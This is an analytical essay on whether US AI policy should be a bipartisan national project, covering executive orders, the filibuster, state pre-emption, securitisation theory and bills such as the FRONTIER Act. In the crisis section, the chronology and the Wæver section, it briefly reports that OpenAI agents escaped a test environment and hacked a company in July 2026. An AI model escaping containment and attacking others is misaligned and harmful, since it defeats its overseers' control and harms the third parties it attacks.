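# Should AI Development Be a National-Unity Project? Party Consensus, Security Framing and Policy Made in a Crisis

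## What it could mean to treat AI as a national project

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and the best known are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Their models write software, answer questions and help with research. Some also work as agents, carrying out a long series of steps on a computer without a person approving each one. Some politicians argue that a country should treat AI development as a shared national undertaking and keep it out of party politics, as people often expect it to do in a war or a pandemic. The dispute is sharpest in the United States, where people on either side often have different undertakings in mind.

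No agreed test marks where the frontier begins, so lawmakers use stand-ins such as the amount of computation used to train a model. A 2026 Utah bill, which Broadband Breakfast describes in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), covered developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, has the same threshold. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. His bill would pause work on systems above 10^25 operations, a tenth as much, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A fixed threshold is easy to check but becomes outdated as the frontier advances.

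On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as STL.News reported in *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). In an official American document, "Super Intelligence" may now refer to an ordinary chatbot.

Governments want frontier AI and fear it, partly for the same reasons. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls AI the driving force behind the US economy and cites an American commander who said it had cut the work of identifying targets in Iran from hours or days to seconds. The dangers he describes come from the same abilities. He writes that AI tools now beat the best human specialists at finding flaws in secure software, and can guide someone with no training in biology through engineering a dangerous virus. They would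 also let a government search every citizen's location, payment and browsing records at trivial cost. A model that finds flaws in software helps both defenders who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them, so a government can't simply get the benefits without the risks.

### Three meanings of national unity

Cross-party consensus is agreement between rival parties on rules that survive a change of government because the new majority chooses to keep them. The parties can still fight about everything else, including how well the government applies the rules. One attempt at such consensus is the push by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, for a vote on their joint AI bill, reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

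In a state-led programme, the government funds or directs AI development as a national mission. Proposals for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, are of this kind. A government could run such a programme with the votes of only one party, even if all the others objected.

The third meaning is a rally behind the executive, in which the government asks the public and the parties to support its course and treats criticism as disloyal. The government can do this without a statute or a budget.

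Language from all three appeared within a few days in September 2026, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. Hillary Clinton appealed for consensus, saying that AI was becoming "too dangerous" for partisanship to paralyse Washington. She then praised Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that hurried the development of a COVID-19 vaccine, and proposed to put an AI commission "on warp speed". Operation Warp Speed was a state-led effort to produce something, whereas the commission would work out how to regulate AI. Trump wrote of a conspiracy against AI that pleased only China, and added, "Conspiracy Theorists, Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers, BEWARE!" According to the Romanian agency Mediafax, in *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale*, he later wrote that the White House regards anyone who says "artificial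 intelligence" instead of his preferred term as an "enemy", though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant this.

Support for one kind of unity can be mistaken for support for another. Suppose a government asks every party in parliament to back a single National AI Plan with three parts: companies must report accidents, the state spends 20 billion on its own laboratory, and the parties hold back their criticism until the country has won the race. A pollster asks 100 voters about each part. Seventy want the parties to agree on accident reporting, 45 want the laboratory, and 25 think the opposition should stop criticising. The prime minister announces that 70 per cent of the country supports the plan. But supporting the plan means supporting all three parts, and at most 25 of the voters do. The number could be zero, because there may be no voter who belongs to all three groups.

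Now an opposition member votes for accident reporting but against the laboratory, because she expects one company to get most of the money. The prime minister accuses her of breaking national unity, though she has joined the consensus on the only shared rule on offer. The accusation persuades only listeners who move from approving of parties agreeing on rules to demanding that parties stop objecting. This can happen without bad faith. The same confusion can also help an opponent of the government, who can defeat a sensible reporting rule by describing it as a loyalty test. When someone appeals to unity, it helps to ask exactly what a person who refused would be refusing.

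Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Wiblin wants stronger AI laws, and the figure is evidence that the public wants safety rules. But it doesn't measure support for a federal laboratory or for Congress following the president's lead.

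### Who can decide what in the United States

Congress passes bills, the president signs or vetoes them, and states make their own laws where federal law allows. Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the use or development of AI, though California and some other states have their own rules, as KUNR noted in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Much federal AI policy has therefore come through executive orders, the president's written instructions to the government.

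An executive order has the force of law only if the president is using a power that comes from the Constitution or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. The service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes two further limits. A president can't use an order to spend more than Congress has appropriated, so a state-led AI programme of any size would probably need Congress to fund it. Each president may also revoke earlier presidents' orders. In 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

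Trump did this on a much larger scale. Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236* counts 91 Joe Biden orders that he revoked in January and February 2025, 67 of them with one signature. Biden's main order on AI safety, from October 2023, was among the 67. A president can't repeal a statute alone, so people who want AI rules to outlast one administration look to Congress.

The main obstacle there is the Senate. A senator who holds the floor may speak indefinitely, and a simple majority cannot cut off debate on a bill. Opponents can use this to keep a bill from reaching a vote, a tactic called a filibuster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, ending debate requires sixteen senators to file a motion. The Senate normally waits until the second day of session after that, and then three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must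 vote for the motion. Even the prospect of a filibuster can lead a bill's sponsors to accept changes they dislike.

After the November 2026 elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 of the 435 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, they need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, which leaves them 11 senators and about 31 representatives short. The 60-vote rule may not last. Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish it, and Cole, in *Pence Lauds Thune For Saving The Filibuster*, found people in both parties urging their own side to do so while in the majority. Abolishing the rule would not change the number of votes needed to override a veto.

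The Senate's 60-vote rule encourages cross-party consensus, because a bill that gets 60 votes usually has support in both parties. But when no bill gets 60, the rule can have the opposite effect, leaving policy to executive orders that the next president can undo.

A national AI project could affect the states through pre-emption, meaning federal law or action that overrides state laws. People dispute whether a president can achieve this without a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws his administration finds "onerous". Alan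 Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The order put pressure on states through lawsuits and lost grants, but did not itself eliminate any state laws. Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on the suits that Musk's company and the Justice Department brought against it.

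Congress could pre-empt state law with a ceiling, which bars states from going further than the federal rule, or with a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand. The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, began as a ceiling on state rules for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Trahan published an outline that turns it into a floor. Matt Schruers, who speaks for technology companies, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The dispute does not follow party lines, since the White House that called his bill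 "unfixable" was also Republican.

The security agencies gained a larger part in October 2026, when Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at the head of a new Super Intelligence Force. A senior Pentagon technology official is among its other leaders. Trump had said that he would model it on the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The group has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities and to suggest how the government could use its existing powers to respond better to AI incidents, Cybernews reported in *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. This coordinating role falls some way short of a state-led programme and gives the intelligence agencies no new legal power over AI companies.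 Still, Clayton, who now leads on AI policy, had called the technology a "national security issue" a month earlier. Political scientists call it securitisation when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics.

### What counts as a domestic crisis

A domestic crisis is a period when public order, constitutional procedure or the government's authority is in serious dispute. Commentators and politicians use "crisis" more loosely about the United States in 2026, and the three developments they cite fit this definition to different degrees.

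The conflict between the parties fits it best. Early in the year, federal agents shot and killed two American citizens in Minneapolis. Democrats then refused for months to fund the immigration enforcement agencies without reforms. CBS News reported in *Thune says it's still an "open question"* that Republicans finally passed the funding alone through reconciliation, a budget procedure that bypasses the Senate's 60-vote rule. The dispute was over what the government's agents may do to citizens, and the parties did not settle it by agreement.

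The second development is the backlash against data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The firm counts more than 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres. Landes gives a lower figure, about 33 out of roughly 45, and adds that voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Either count shows strong discontent, but voting on a building permit is ordinary procedure and doesn't put the government's authority in doubt.

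The third is alarm about AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked a private company. Then a former Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction spread widely online, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. The Los Angeles Times reported that Obama and Clinton urged Democrats to treat the threats from AI as an acute national security crisis. They feared the technology itself, which could cause great harm even if the country's politics were entirely calm. McGuire has in mind a future crisis that comes after years without legislation. He argues that the longer Congress puts off serious work on AI, the more likely its eventual response will be hasty, too weak to protect people and still damaging to American competitiveness.

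### Chronology

- 20 January 2021: Biden takes office and reverses major Trump policies by executive order.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
- January and February 2025: Trump revokes 91 of Biden's orders, including the one on AI safety.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws.
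- July 2026: OpenAI discovers that its agents have escaped a test environment and hacked a company.
- 29 September 2026: AI companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House, and Trump orders agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both chambers of Congress.

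## How an issue becomes a security matter

When Clayton called AI a "national security issue" in September 2026, he was describing the technology, but he was also making a claim about what the government may do. Voters tolerate secrecy and haste in the name of security that they would resist elsewhere. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the best-known theory of how this works in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Political scientists call them the Copenhagen School, after the city where they worked. They describe securitisation as the move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", in a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?*

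### The steps of the theory

The process begins with a securitising actor, someone with enough authority to get a hearing, such as a president, a general or a famous scientist. The actor names something that has to survive, which theorists call the referent object. This is usually the state, though in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* it is national identity. The actor then describes an existential threat to this object and asks for extraordinary measures, which the ordinary rules would forbid or slow down. Finally, an audience accepts or rejects the claim. Until it accepts, the actor has made only a "securitising move".

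Suppose a president tells Congress that a rival country is months away from an AI model that could shut down the electricity grid, and asks it to exempt new data centres from environmental review and from lawsuits. The president is the securitising actor, his own country is the object, the rival's model is the threat and the exemption is the extraordinary measure. If Congress passes the exemption, he has securitised AI. If Congress instead decides that the grid needs better software and that the data centres can wait for their permits, his move has failed, even if he was right about the rival.

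The audience is the hardest part to identify. Voters might believe the president while Congress refuses to go along. If he bypasses Congress with an executive order, the people whose acceptance counts are the officials who carry out the order, the companies that comply with it and the judges who hear the lawsuits.

Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), compares calling something a security problem to making a promise or a bet. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and an official who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. In this early essay, Wæver writes that "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so," but he also describes how their declarations can fail. Communist governments in Eastern Europe had long treated almost any contact with the West as a danger to the survival of their system. In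 1989 this claim stopped working, which Wæver attributes to a failure inside the ruling circle, where nobody was willing to step forward and call the others to order.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Wæver called the return of an issue to normal politics "desecuritisation", and his slogan was "less security, more politics!" In normal politics, people bargain openly over an issue and weigh it against other goods under ordinary procedure.

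Wæver distrusted claims that an issue is a security matter because rulers can use them to protect themselves and to change the rules on their opponents at any moment. The word "security" also traditionally suggests an enemy attacking and a state defending itself. Wæver argued that this fits environmental damage badly, because people rarely cause such damage on purpose. Some dangers from AI are also unintended. For example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 without any hostile government directing them.

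Wæver takes an example of the alternative from the Cold War. The West German leader Willy Brandt tried to stabilise the existing order in Eastern Europe, reasoning that governments that felt safer would have fewer excuses to suppress change at home. Wæver thinks this policy helped soften the regimes, though he concedes that it did not itself bring about the revolutions of 1989.

He also wrote that after 1989 security analysts began treating the economy, the environment, migration and drugs as security issues, partly to keep themselves relevant and employed. Critics of American foreign policy now complain that everything has become national security. The field expanded greatly with the National Security Act of 1947, which did not define the term, and the oil embargo of 1973 brought energy into it. Since the attacks of September 2001, officials and campaigners have added ransomware, climate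 change, protective medical equipment, critical minerals and AI. They seldom remove the security label from an issue because it attracts attention.

This complaint is a problem for the theory. If officials attach the word to everything, saying it no longer has much effect, and Clayton may have meant only that AI is important. The measures a speaker asks for are probably better evidence of securitisation than the speaker's vocabulary.

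### Threats, risks and ordinary bargaining

People often discuss security without naming an enemy or asking for emergency powers. To account for this, *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) separates threat-based from risk-based securitisation, using a scheme that Rhinard and colleagues developed for climate policy. The last column of the table applies the scheme to an invented case, an AI model that could help an amateur design a virus.

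| Way of talking | What the speaker describes | What it justifies | The virus case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based securitisation | An enemy or a direct danger to survival | Secrecy and action free of the usual limits | The government seizes the model before a hostile state can use it |
| Risk-based securitisation | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precaution and safety margins | Developers test every model and stop well short of the dangerous level |
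| Normal politics | A problem that people can measure and adjust | Trade-offs with other goods | Legislators weigh the cost of testing against the benefit to medical research |

Risk-based securitisation is hard to distinguish from normal politics. Regulators of aircraft and medicines routinely require safety margins, and few people would call that securitisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept this point about one of their own examples, the requirement in Biden's 2023 order that developers of large models report on training and tests. They consider the order securitising because Biden treated AI as an exceptional risk and said national security was at stake.

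They see costs in both kinds of securitisation. Talk of threats draws money towards strategic interests and sustains a sense of crisis that makes surveillance easier to defend. Talk of risks can leave people with a vague, unending insecurity that leads them to police themselves. The authors still prefer talk of risks, because a government can manage a risk for decades under published rules and agree on those rules with other countries. In the long run they would like AI to become a matter of normal politics.

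### When the thing to protect is humanity

Speakers can also securitise an issue as a threat to all of humanity, which Buzan and Wæver call macrosecuritisation. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009) recalls why the Copenhagen School had mostly studied states. Countries easily cast each other as threats, while a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole world struggles to find an audience. Humanity also lacks the outsiders who sharpen a nation's sense of itself.

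In his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why attempts at macrosecuritisation have usually failed. Because no world authority can speak and act for humanity, he argues, the great powers decide how to respond. Their leaders hear one account in which everybody faces a common threat and has to restrain it together, and a competing one in which the nation faces its rivals and needs every advantage. When the national account wins, leaders fear the rival more than the common threat, and each government keeps the dangerous technology in case the other does.

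According to Sears, which account prevails depends on the stability of the balance of power, the strength and aims of the domestic groups promoting each account, and leaders' beliefs about the threats. He studied the effort to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

The explanation depends mostly on these conditions. Sears makes agreement between the great powers the central factor, but a successful macrosecuritisation already consists mostly of such agreement. Sears also has only three cases, and the AI case is unfinished. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* examines the same atomic talks, along with climate negotiations between 1987 and 1992, and finds a different obstacle. It argues that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global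 threats, treating them as permanent features of the world. Officials who think this way may see no emergency, even when they have no rival to fear.

Sears's account fits how American politicians argue about AI. Senators who fear that AI could kill everyone have a reason to support a national programme for America to build it first if they also believe that China will build it regardless.

### What officials and experts have said about AI

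Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested these categories on 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, scientific organisations, individual experts, CNN and the New York Times. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". They took the first codes from the theory and added others after an initial reading, then counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

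Their clearest contrast is between Biden's order and a report by the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Congress created to advise it and the president. Passages about militarisation made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order. Passages about regulation made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. They also counted 696 references to China in the report, and they classify the report as threat-based and the order as risk-based.

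They think the difference comes mainly from the institutions, since a security commission has a mandate to look for adversaries. They also suggest that the president matters, because most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, and Trump's 2020 order on the government's use of AI, one of the texts they studied, counts against it because it reads more like risk management.

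Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells may have cited the wrong report from the commission. Their reference list gives the interim report of November 2019, but 696 references to China look like far too many for it. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) is about 268,000 characters long, so China would have to come up roughly once every sixty words. It comes up five times before page 9, including once in the table of contents. A later section deals with China directly, but it would need to supply hundreds of mentions. The commission issued another interim report in October 2020, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*, and the final report followed in March 2021. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells may have coded the final report, which is much longer, but their article doesn't show whether they did. If so, the percentages describe a text published after Biden took office, which would weaken the link they suggest between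 threat talk and Trump.

The authors also chose government texts that explicitly discuss national security, technological risk or emerging threats, so the sample can't show how common such talk is in AI policy as a whole. They don't report checking whether a second reader would code the passages the same way. Both work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which also funded the study, so their preference for managing global risks is unsurprising.

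A larger difficulty is that the codes pick up a document's subject as well as its attitude. The highest militarisation share cited, 43.7%, belongs to a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, whose role is to inform Congress, not to campaign. The report discussed weapons because its subject required it, and a text opposing military uses of AI might score just as high.

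The commission's report also shows how threat talk can lead to ordinary requests. The commissioners wrote in 2019, "We are in a strategic competition. AI will be at the center." They asked the government and society to find a common purpose and the "national will" of earlier critical moments. This appeal to national unity rested on security. Yet Fortune (2019) reported that they wanted more money for AI research and a workforce trained in AI. Congress can provide both through a normal budget. They also wanted to preserve free inquiry and the rule of law. This is barely securitisation by the Copenhagen School's definition, because the commissioners described a rival at length but proposed few measures outside the normal rules.

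Four shorter cases show what the theory can classify and where it is hard to apply. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assign the kinds in the last column.

| Text | Object to protect | Danger | What the writers want | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Humanity | Extinction | A "global priority" | Threat-based macrosecuritisation |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, Beijing statement, 2024 | Humanity | Catastrophic or existential risk | Joint research and international rules | Risk-based macrosecuritisation |
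| Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, 2024 | The "free world", led by the United States | China and other rivals | A state AI project | Threat-based, national |
| Biden's order, 2023 | National security | Misuse in areas such as biotechnology and hacking | Reports and tests | Risk-based, national |

Aschenbrenner's essay is the easiest to classify because he names an enemy, sets a deadline and proposes an unusual measure. He once worked at OpenAI and has since founded an AI investment firm, so Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that his interests may affect his views. The Beijing statement came from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Its signatories believed that research and a "prudent international governance regime" could reduce most of the risk, and they named no country as the threat.

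The extinction statement is harder to classify as threat-based or risk-based. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published it in May 2023 as a single sentence that ranks the danger of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it threat-based because it concerns survival and because governments have responded to the danger of nuclear war with exceptional measures. But the signatories named no enemy and proposed no measures. Governments have responded to pandemics with everything from routine vaccination to closing borders, so the comparison doesn't show which response the signatories wanted. The statement is clearly macrosecuritisation, but whether it is about a threat or a risk depends on what the reader assumes about the intended response.

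The statement's brevity probably helped it attract so many names, because someone who wanted a treaty and someone who wanted a national laboratory could both sign. That brevity also makes it weak evidence of agreement on policy. A poll showing support for "unity" can hide disagreement about the plan in the same way.

The four texts are securitising moves, and none of them is enough on its own to show that an audience accepted it. Counting words in speeches and reports can't show what listeners did next either.

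### Objections to the theory

Securitisation theory offers no way to tell whether a threat is real. E-International Relations summarises the school's view that an issue becomes a security issue because an actor has defined it as an existential threat, not because it objectively is one. This is defensible as a way to study politics, since a historian can explain how a government persuaded people to support a war without first establishing what weapons the enemy had. But someone choosing a policy also needs to know whether the threat is real. A government can treat an imaginary danger as an emergency or a real emergency as a routine matter, and Wæver's preference for normal politics guards only against the first mistake. McGuire's claim that AI can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus is for biologists to assess.

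Critics also say that the theory assumes exceptional measures are bad. The fear behind this assumption is reasonable. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, lists what people associate with securitisation, including a stronger executive, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights. But sometimes a country needs to act fast. Wæver himself writes that a country needs adequate military strength when a foreign army crosses its border, and he quotes Buzan's observation that the security label can mobilise people for an urgent and unprecedented response. The Copenhagen School's position is better read as a long-term preference than as a rule for every case.

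Normal politics has drawbacks too. Congress has debated AI under its ordinary procedures for years without passing a broad law, and a fast-growing danger may become serious before 60 senators agree on a bill. That doesn't make emergency powers a good substitute, but a fair comparison compares them with what Congress is likely to do, including its delays, rather than with an ideal debate that ends in a sensible law.

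Sears's account can make it easy to overlook a danger of speaking for humanity, which is that someone has to decide what humanity's survival requires. Sears had earlier proposed "existential security", a policy framework built around the survival of humankind. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether this would safeguard humanity or globalise power. In an extreme case that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a government sets up mass surveillance to stop anyone from developing a technology that could destroy civilisation. If a global authority could suspend the rules to save humanity, as a government might to save its country, there would be nobody outside it to object.

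A measure that a government takes for selfish reasons can also protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy of the model, given enough computing power. If the United States forces its leading AI companies to guard their weights from China, terrorists and criminals will also find them harder to steal. That makes people in other countries safer, even though officials weren't trying to protect them. Similarly, a state that fears an attack on its own people might tighten the checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which would make biological attacks harder elsewhere.

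The precedent for this argument is biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme because it wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and this lowered the risk for the whole world. Other states also dismantled their programmes for national reasons before they negotiated the convention that Sears studied. On this view, national securitisation can be a step towards protecting humanity, and Sears's conclusion looks too pessimistic as a general rule.

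Securitisation can also lead the other way, as in the paper's example of a government that bombs a rival's data centres because it fears that the rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead. The paper concludes that the effect of securitisation depends less on whose survival a speaker invokes than on how the speaker frames the danger and which measure follows. This seems right, but the paper's AI examples are hypothetical, and locking up a model's weights guards only against theft without restraining the company or government that already has the model.

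The theory's focus on speech may also cause it to miss changes that nobody announces. Davutoğlu, in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power*, describes defence units trying out frontier models, federal agencies seeking early access to them and officials consulting AI executives about competition with other countries. None of these steps looks dramatic, but she argues that together they bring AI under the security agencies before civilian rules are ready, and she warns of "unexamined securitisation". In the Copenhagen School's theory an audience can refuse, but here no president asks Congress for anything, and the public has no obvious occasion to say no. A purchase alone is weak evidence of securitisation, though, because armies also buy lorries and accounting software without taking either out of normal politics. A better sign would be a rule that applies to AI only because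 an agency has classified it as a security matter, such as one that keeps test results from the public.

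## The argument for agreement between the parties

If security agencies can take over AI policy without anyone announcing it, a law that both parties helped to write would at least make the choice public. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, gave another reason when they published an earlier draft in June 2026. They wrote in a joint article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

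The case for cross-party consensus has four premises:

1. AI will have consequences that outlast any one government.
2. Reversing policy after each election is costly.
3. The parties already agree on enough to pass a law.
4. What they agree on is good policy.

The conclusion that Congress should act now depends on every premise of the argument. Someone can believe that AI will matter for decades and that policy reversals are wasteful, and still oppose a bill because the parties agree only on its title or because they agree on something harmful.

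### What the proposals would require

Dean Ball, who advised Trump's White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden's, wrote a joint article for the New York Times in May 2026, which also appears as the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). They argue that AI poses immediate risks to national security and that Washington has no strong plan to address them. According to AI Law Wiki's *News-Ball-Buchanan-Bipartisan-AI-Security-May-2026* (2026), they want tighter export controls on advanced AI chips and mandatory safety audits. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter article, quotes their proposal for "independent expert bodies overseen by the government" to check developers' safety claims. The chip controls are aimed at foreign rivals and the audits at American companies, so the package offers something to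 people with different fears.

Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the Great American AI Act, was much broader. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists provisions on subjects ranging from teacher training to layoffs caused by AI. The central part would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a licensed outside organisation to check both their compliance and the quality of the plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards office in the Commerce Department, would license these organisations. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatened death or serious injury. The draft would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

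A bill this broad would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it up. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the House Science Committee approved eleven bills containing most of the original bill's provisions in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act. According to the bill's *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), every company that trains a model above the computing threshold would have to publish a report with each new model and disclose serious incidents. A company with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also have to publish a risk plan and undergo a yearly audit. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need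 an outside organisation to judge continuously whether the plan is good enough.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning roughly that it could soon contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could challenge either in court.

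OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before the June draft, proposes "reverse federalism", in which states try out similar safety laws, Congress adopts the common parts and federal law then overrides state laws on the same risks. CAISI would test the most capable models before their public release once it had the staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not stop a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty.

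Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, reviewed the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). She finds that the blueprint relies on things that don't exist yet, such as agreed ways to measure loss of control and a pool of qualified auditors. She worries most that Congress could override state laws as soon as a bill takes effect, while the federal tests would take years to develop, so companies might face neither in the meantime.

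Khan also objects to the deadline. If CAISI can finish four evaluations in the time allowed and companies submit ten models, six can go on sale with their evaluations unfinished, so the requirement is weakest when companies are releasing the most models. Khan would fund the office to keep pace, or give it a limited extension when it runs late. She notes that eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests. The two companies agree that the government should evaluate frontier models but disagree about whether it should be able to act on a bad result.

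The Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, ran a commission on AI from October 2025 to June 2026, with two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress as honorary co-chairs. The council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) calls for a long-term national strategy that politicians would sustain "across political cycles". It recommends more federal research money, immigration reform, new energy supply, a federal framework that covers transparency and incident reporting, and a national scorecard to track progress. It comes closest of the four to a general programme of national unity, and it asks Congress to spend and build the most.

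### Why one government's policy may not be enough

The argument for agreement between the parties is stronger for decisions that a later government can't undo. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a president elected two years later can't recall the copies. Importance alone doesn't call for agreement. Ball and Buchanan expect AI to be one of the most significant technologies in human history, and they may be right, but pensions also matter for decades, and few people expect the parties to stop fighting over them.

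Oversight also takes a long time to build. Khan cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled which incidents they must report. A president who began a similar scheme for AI could serve a full four-year term and leave office before the first report arrived, and would need successors willing to finish it. This is probably the best reason to want support from both parties, because it holds even for people who think the dangers of AI are fairly ordinary.

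The cost of policy reversals is harder to establish. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast people will adopt AI. The estimate also measures the cost of differences between states, while the argument for consensus depends on the cost of changes from one government to the next.

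Pressure from the companies a rule covers, or from another level of government, can undo the rule even if no new party takes power. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024 under Governor Jared Polis, who also signed its replacement in May 2026, before the lawsuits from Musk's company and the Justice Department had been decided. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported. Abandoning a rule is a loss only if the rule was worth keeping, and companies and safety campaigners disagreed about that in Colorado's case.

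### How much the parties in Congress agree on

The parties agree most clearly on China. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that lawmakers at a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026 showed bipartisan support for keeping America's lead in AI. In January of that year, according to Lawfare, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversary nations.

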